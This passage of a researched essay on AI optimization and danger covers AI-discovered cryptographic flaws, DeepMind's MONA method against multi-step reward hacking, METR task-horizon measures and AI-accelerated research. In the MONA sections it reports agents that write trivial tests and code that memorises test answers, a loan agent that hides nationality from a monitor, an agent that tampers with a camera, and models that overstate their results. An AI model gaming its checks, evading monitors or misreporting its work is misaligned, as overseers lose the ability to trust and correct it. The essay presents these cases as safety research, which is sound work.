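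Even an accurate statement may not be the one a reader cares about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is about a fluid under a smooth outside force, which the official prize problem allows. A reader who wants to know about a fluid with no outside force needs a different theorem.

Checking a proof also doesn't show how far the agents departed from human ideas. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been using an approach developed by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and in August they proved a blowup for the Euler equations. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumors related to their work. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, and said that its proofs differed significantly. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.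 AlphaGo's imitation network estimated the probability that a human would play a given move, but nobody has a comparable figure for a proof.

### General systems on narrow tasks

AlphaZero had a separately trained network for each game, and the chess network was useful only for chess. In 2026 the tasks were still narrow, but most of the systems were not. For example, a model that OpenAI described as general-purpose disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

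A system that works on a narrow question can still have broad abilities. AlphaZero couldn't send a deceptive email even with an email account, but a general-purpose model that proves theorems can also write such an email, so its safety has to come from its goals or from limits on its access. In the Navier–Stokes project, the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI monitored and isolated them. Live network connections and company credit cards would not make the same agents better at mathematics, but with them the agents could do far more damage.

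The recent results came from a different kind of system than the non-agent theorem prover Yudkowsky thought would be easier to build, but they don't show he was wrong about that. OpenAI proved its most famous theorem with thousands of general-purpose agents that exchanged messages for days. This is some evidence that mathematical capability and breadth go together in the systems companies choose to build, but weak evidence that they have to, since companies have commercial reasons to build general models anyway.

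### Dangerous answers from a safe search

These cases suggest a hopeful strategy of isolating an AI and letting it search as hard as it can for answers that a checker can verify. The search then can't exploit a faulty scorer, and the system can't act on the outside world. Cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, shows what this strategy leaves out.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help keep internet traffic secure. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted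 access to them and withheld their methods. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but he considered it a matter of national security.

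Both companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how freely the models worked. That hardly matters for this danger, because once a person has a working attack written down, it will still work even if the AI is switched off. The people who use the attack can supply all the autonomy and access needed to do harm.

An exact check gives no protection here, because it tests only whether the mathematics is right, which both attackers and defenders want. Green points out that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A verified attack is proven to work, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a plausible one from a chatbot that may fail.

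Earlier findings show how much the danger depends on where people use the mathematics. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, which researchers had already found using an Anthropic model. These attacks affected no system in production, and the company published them. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical method against the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, independent cryptographers noted that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. The December findings called for secrecy because they concerned cryptography that people now rely on. A developer who measured only search power, breadth and autonomy could not tell which results to publish and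 which to withhold.

The harm can also come long after the search. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they could. If a spy service has already copied an informant's messages, better encryption next year will protect later messages but not those copies.

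For now, the main protection is that the people who have the findings keep them secret while others replace the vulnerable systems. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, urged organizations to replace these systems as soon as possible (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Secrecy may not last, because anyone could discover the same mathematical weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

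Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a different danger, an AI that pursues the wrong goals. Supporters of the hopeful strategy can say that checkable search still avoids that danger, and the mathematical cases so far support this. But the danger premise makes an exception for strong optimizers with the right goals, and the right goals may not be enough here, because a model whose only goal is to help defenders may still produce an attack that someone steals. Developers can respond by controlling who sees the answers and training models to refuse certain questions, without reducing search power in the rest of mathematics.

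### How far such results are transformative

A theorem can be a great achievement yet change little outside mathematics. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The proof concerns a special vortex under a carefully balanced force, so engineers and forecasters have little reason to change their methods because of it.

Cryptography comes closer, because a mathematical result there can shift power between states by itself. A government that could secretly read its rivals' messages would gain a large advantage in war and diplomacy. But replacement standards already exist, and Martin reported Whitehouse as saying that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. The December findings have sped up an expensive upgrade, a far smaller effect than an industrial revolution.

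The better case for calling this work transformative is that it produces many results with little effort. In October, OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received, most of them from one prompt. A 9% success rate is very useful when a checker can easily pick out the successes, and it would help anyone whose problems can be checked this way. Some engineering problems can, such as showing that a program meets a precise specification. AI could also speed up the parts of AI research that have measurable results, which could matter far more than any single theorem.

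Much of the economy lacks such a checker. If a model spent a few hours on each of 4,000 new drugs it proposed, and 9% of them worked, doctors would still need years of laboratory work and clinical trials to find out which ones.

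## Training on short horizons for long tasks

When developers can't check an AI's results exactly, they have to reward results that look good to whatever scorer they have. An AI that works through many steps can then use early steps to make later ones look better, like a student who writes their own exam. This is multi-step reward hacking, in which the AI needs at least two of the steps to get the high score.

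*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, developed at Google DeepMind, that is meant to prevent it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method leaves the task horizon long but cuts the optimization horizon, usually to a single step. The trained AI is like the cathedral mason paid by the day, except that the paymaster also judges how much each day's work will help the cathedral.

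### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximizes the reward r for that action plus the expected rewards for everything that follows:

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and adds an approval term A:

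r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁)

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or another AI, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an AI writes a checklist for repairing a building and then does the repairs, and its reward for the repairs is the share of the checklist they meet. The overseer gives a reward of 0.8 for a thorough checklist and 0.6 for an oddly easy one. The repairs earn 0.5 against the thorough checklist and 1.0 against the easy one. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the easy checklist because its total reward is 1.6, compared with 1.3 for the thorough one. MONA favors the thorough checklist because it compares only 0.8 and 0.6 when it trains the first step. The overseer doesn't have to work out why the AI wrote the easy checklist, as long as it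 looks slightly worse to them.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, distinguish two ways an AI can learn to prepare for the future. Its training can pass later rewards back to earlier actions, which can produce plans that no human understands. Alternatively, an overseer who has thought about the future can reward the earlier actions directly, and will reward only plans whose value they can see. MONA relies on the second method. Unlike a quantilizer, it doesn't tie the system to actions that people would take, since the overseer can approve of a good idea that no human would have had.

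A low discount factor (γ) would also shorten the horizon, but without a sharp cutoff. With γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, so a large enough reward could justify preparing a hack. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which means they don't discount and early actions get full credit for a reward at the end.

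### No incentive to control later states

The main theorem of Farquhar and colleagues uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An action affects the immediate state, each state affects the next, and each state also affects the reward at that step. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that its training maximizes.

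In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts, so paths to reward run through every later state. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of those states, including the state of any sensor or test that will determine a later reward. Under MONA, the only paths that count end at the current reward and the current approval, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, even if it knows how.

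Even where the theorem applies, the agent has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, by persuasion or deceit if necessary. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, which may differ from what the finished system wants. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a trained agent might have long-term goals of its own and choose a single action that commits its later selves to them. MONA wouldn't reward such an action, but doesn't rule it out. So the theorem doesn't refute Soares's argument that a system capable of long tasks will tend to want things.

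### Writing tests and judging loans

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Within each setting, both methods used the same feedback but differed in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions. The comparison comes close to varying only the optimization horizon while holding breadth, access and the task fixed.

In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed. This setup imitates work like research or complex software development, where people may have to rely on an AI to help define success. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it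 to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers did ten training runs with each method.

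Easy tests can be correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent avoided them. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Lindner said that the rating model probably also gave more thorough tests higher ratings, though its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never tried a rater that judged correctness alone. The short horizon removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the agent probably wrote good ones because of the rater and tendencies it already had.

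In the loan setting, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

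MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information, which suggests that the monitor did not teach it to hide what it was doing. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The reward for the later decision was enough for the agent to learn the hidden signal.

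### Two thresholds in a gridworld

The third setting is a simple game on a four-by-four grid, which let the researchers vary the optimization horizon from 1 step to the full 50. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point for every box, so it can score twice if it blocks the camera first.

For approval, the researchers used the future reward that an expert who always plays as intended could expect from each position. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it began to tamper with the camera from some starting positions, and eventually from all of them. The game could last 50 steps in every case, so the length of the task alone didn't cause the tampering.

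The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the job, because it had to make up for the overseer's mistakes with its own planning. In the interview, Lindner said horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced good behavior without tampering.

These results give concrete versions of the thresholds D and T in the pessimistic argument. D is the horizon at which tampering becomes worthwhile, which depends on how many steps the hack takes. When the researchers changed the game so that obstructing the camera took more boxes, D rose. T is the horizon at which the agent does its job, which depends on the quality of the approval. With perfect approval, T is one step. As approval gets worse, T rises toward D and the safe range between them shrinks.

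The order premise, that T is at least as high as D, is therefore false in this game unless the overseer is very poor. Pushing a box into a hole is not a transformative task, and a developer with a real task wouldn't know D in advance. But the game shows that T depends on the overseer as well as the task, since a better overseer can make a long task possible at a horizon where the known hack gives the agent no advantage.

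Lindner acknowledged that random errors are also fairly harmless because they seldom favor the exact steps that set up a hack, and an overseer consistently biased toward those steps would be worse. Random errors can still do damage if they are large enough. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to be useful, but it avoided tampering better than it did with very noisy approval.

Another test shows that MONA can correct an agent that already uses the hack, as well as keep one from stumbling on it. The researchers took an agent that always tampered with the camera and retrained it with MONA. The agent stopped tampering and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch.

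### When approval depends on outcomes

A short horizon doesn't help if information about the final outcome gets into the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and using its score as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that swayed the fixed copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Training still optimized one step at a time, but the reward for that step now included the result of the next one.

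The same could happen with a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well an action will turn out. Some traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without revealing why. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing it was one.

Filan pointed out that an overseer is at risk when they foresee that a strange step will lead to a high score but not how the AI will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the score has no reason to approve of the step, and one who also understands the method will disapprove. Filan's example is an AI that sets up a corporate structure that will clearly make money, by means the overseer can't see. Lindner thought such cases less likely than the other two, but agreed that they could happen and that designers have no general way to choose a safe approval signal.

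Filan put to Lindner a related objection that Richard Ngo had raised in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. If the overseer imagines a bestseller and doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, approval rewards the propaganda from the start. Lindner accepted that such behavior could score highest even under MONA, but argued that training is unlikely to find it because each small step toward it would have to look better than honest work.

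### What a short horizon gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming setting, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognized the test cases and returned the expected answers. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually do less damage, because one step gives the agent fewer options and less time to reach situations that people don't understand.

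Flattery is another single-step hack, and it shows why approval has to take long-term effects into account. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on users' immediate satisfaction can favor instant gratification over their long-term welfare, including their thinking skills and relationships. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies has a short optimization horizon, but its raters may also be short-sighted.

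Training on whole conversations doesn't solve this by itself. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models exploited flaws in the reward model whether they trained on one reply or on a whole simulated conversation, and some of the tricks were the same in both cases.

The other drawback is lower capability. A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't recognize the value of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol, which they think would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They add that the move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. With a faulty scorer, a high-scoring move that baffles experts might be brilliant or might exploit an error, and people may not be able to tell which.

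Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example too pessimistic. Lee and the commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that Go programs have discovered are harder to appreciate, but they often make sense after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead might therefore approve of many of them. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgment as the approval signal and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

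Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert could expect after it, a perfectly optimized MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, and is therefore optimal if the expert is. Lindner was optimistic about larger gains because judging is often easier than inventing. A research supervisor can recognize an excellent proposal they would never have thought of, and an AI trained on such judgments might become a much better researcher than its supervisor.

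Lengthening the horizon doesn't always improve performance either. Suppose an agent must choose between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it takes the first path and ends with 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. If it looks three steps ahead, it takes the first path again. Farquhar and colleagues use an example like this to explain why they can't prove that longer horizons always bring more reward, or that shorter ones always prevent hacks.

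There is some evidence that the benefits of length level off in practice. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that agents working through a computer's command line became more reliable as training supervised longer stretches of work, but only up to an intermediate length. This result is only suggestive, because the study varied how much of a task the supervision covered, which isn't quite the horizon that MONA shortens.

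Developers also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which the AI can't cause catastrophic harm. Someone training a research agent might let it work for an hour and then judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day and judge the result. How much harm the agent can do in an hour depends on what it has access to. If it can empty a bank account, even a single command may be too long a step.

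### A learned overseer

The best results in the gridworld used approval from an expert that the researchers had trained on the correct reward. Real developers won't have such an expert. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the expert with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and the other estimated the chance that it would lead to tampering. The difference between the two estimates served as the reward.

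| Training | Tampered with the camera | Behaved as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

Heath calculated the first two rows from data the DeepMind team had released, so they confirm the original result less strongly than a fresh experiment would. The third row comes from Heath's own training and is the best of the learned-overseer runs.

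That agent never tampered with the camera, but it also failed at its task in about 88% of cases. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage a more complicated hack, so the lack of tampering may not be evidence about MONA. Heath makes the same point and adds that longer training might bring back either the missing ability or the tampering. Most of the runs also used a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

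The result is too weak to show that safe approval has to reduce capability this much. It does leave open whether an imperfect overseer can supply enough foresight for the agent to be useful, which is the hardest part of the case for MONA. The learned overseer also had an advantage that real ones may lack. Training a classifier to predict tampering requires someone who can already recognize it, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognize.

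### Horizons in current training

No AI company appears to have reported training a frontier model with MONA. Lindner called the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimizes one response at a time. But newer models have moved away from this approach. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning from outcomes, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it.

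Developers have a practical reason to reward individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that do long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks get longer. Feedback on each step helps, but having people provide it on every task costs too much. Step-level feedback doesn't shorten the optimization horizon by itself, because developers usually add up the rewards for all the steps and train on the total. The ordinary agents in the DeepMind experiments learned to hack when trained this way.

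Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and that MONA would often lower the scores developers measure. They wanted to study the method before much more capable systems needed it. In the discussion under their post, they said the core team had moved on to other work and that they hoped others would test MONA on more realistic tasks.

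Companies have meanwhile kept building models for longer tasks. When one such model took unwanted actions, OpenAI responded by monitoring whole runs and doing further training, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which doesn't mention a shorter optimization horizon.

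## Long paid work and AI research

Companies build models for longer tasks because customers pay for finished work. A program that reliably drafts a whole contract saves a lawyer a day, compared with a few minutes for one that drafts a single clause. Measurements of how well models do long tasks are therefore relevant to the capability premise of the pessimistic argument. They help show which kinds of optimization strength a system needs to change an economy or a science.

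### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of task horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length.
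2. The agent attempts each task six times. An automatic check decides whether each attempt succeeded, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write such a curve in terms of the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

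odds = (h/t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours then has odds of 4 to 1 on a 2-hour task. That is an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. On a 32-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. A buyer who needed 99% reliability would be limited to tasks of about 5 minutes or less.

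Real curves can fall more gradually. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. This eightfold gap corresponds to a β of about two thirds.

The term "time horizon" is easy to misunderstand. An agent with an 8-hour horizon is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so it doesn't work for 8 hours. Such an agent also can't replace a professional for a day, because METR's experts come to each task with little background, like a new hire. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could split them up. Running 1,000 copies of a model on such a job adds search power but doesn't lengthen the task.

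METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

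The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

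### Messier work

METR's usual tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic checks. The November update also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

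Figures from inside AI companies show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's.

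By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Since the agents also finish nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, length explains less of the difficulty there than in METR's suite, and they often fail quite short tasks too. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison also depends on converting one benchmark into another, and it is weak evidence about Anthropic, which has published less internal data. Still, success on week-long tasks in a clean test clearly doesn't imply success on week-long tasks in an office.

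### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests paid work more directly. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

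An AI that fails most of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI's attempt costs $20, and the client spends $60 worth of time checking the result. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer if it fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the average cost is $665, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it is about $432. The AI breaks even at about 13%, so a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could make it commercially useful even if the projects remain the same kind of work. This depends on the client being able to check the work cheaply, which is harder for a structural design than for a cartoon.

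The index combines several quantities. An agent needs breadth to handle animation as well as architecture, a long task horizon to finish a project, and enough autonomy to work from a brief without asking the client about each step. When one model scores 41% and another 21%, the difference could come from any of these, or from more search at run time, since Anthropic ran Fable at high effort. METR's measure holds the subject matter roughly constant, so it is a better guide to task horizon alone. But longer tasks usually involve more actions taken without approval, so autonomy also rises with task length.

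Neither measure requires a long optimization horizon. The MONA experiments showed that AIs with shortened optimization horizons can still do long tasks, and a client paying for one finished animation doesn't need an AI that optimizes for outcomes over the next ten years. Differing from human behavior also doesn't raise an AI's score on the index, because the standard is what a good professional would have delivered.

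### AI research as a test of breadth

A system would need broad abilities to replace freelancers in every field, but it might not need them to transform the world. A system that could do only AI research might produce better systems quickly enough to transform it anyway. AI research is therefore the best area for examining whether a system needs broad abilities to be transformative.

AI already speeds up this research a good deal. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's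 staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the case.

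Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the output of researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In Cotra's model, capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of past growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must triple to double the total. If they supplied two thirds, it must reach 2.5 times its old rate. New algorithms require both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold rise takes four to nine times the labor. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labor.

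Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to that estimate. Kwa (2026) uses the amount of merged code to estimate a lower bound. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the range from two to twelve is wide, so the size of the speed-up remains uncertain.

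Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if progress doubles, or if the company expects progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed from current models.

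This acceleration comes from general-purpose models, so it doesn't prove that a narrow system could do the same. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautioned that it might not extend to other tasks. Skill at persuasion, medicine or finance doesn't obviously help with writing training code and running experiments. If those skills contribute nothing, a developer could in principle leave them out and keep most of the speed-up.

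Choosing what to try is a part of AI research that is hard to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested this skill by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

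Models can speed up research a lot despite being poor at inventing, most likely because people still supply the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's people still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This arrangement combines a long task horizon with limited autonomy, and it already brings large gains.

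Doubling the pace of AI progress is not yet an industrial revolution, but it could lead to one if the acceleration continues. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Forecasters have underestimated the speed-up before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, Epoch AI's test gives reason to expect bottlenecks such as a shortage of good ideas.

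In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. This may be the important result for the pessimistic argument, because it means that, in the opinion of evaluators with unusual access, a system can substantially speed up AI research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Nobody has yet observed whether that remains true up to the transformative level.

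A narrow research system would transform the world mainly through the systems it helped to build, and those would probably be broad. Keeping the research system narrow makes it easier to control, but people would still need to show separately that its successors are safe, and they may no longer understand the research behind those successors.

### How long tasks fail

Longer tasks bring more capability and, if Soares is right, more danger. He argues that a system can hardly finish long tasks without wanting things, because it must keep turning back toward a fixed target. If so, a model that fails at a long task should tend to fail in a consistent direction, toward whatever target it has. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent failures are.

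They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behavior differs between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same error every time, and at 1 its errors have no common direction.

On programming tasks they scored each attempt by which automatic tests the code passed, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a single test, the arithmetic looks like this:

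| How often the code fails the test | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions about risky AI behavior, usually attempting each question or task at least 30 times. Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

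Models usually reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning and, in the software tasks, at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason longer, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a larger budget lets a model correct its mistakes, while an unusually long attempt on the same budget is a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

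The effect of model size also varied. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

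Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, consistent pursuit of a wrong goal becomes less likely relative to accidents as task horizons get longer, and a single scale of optimization strength could not represent that shift.

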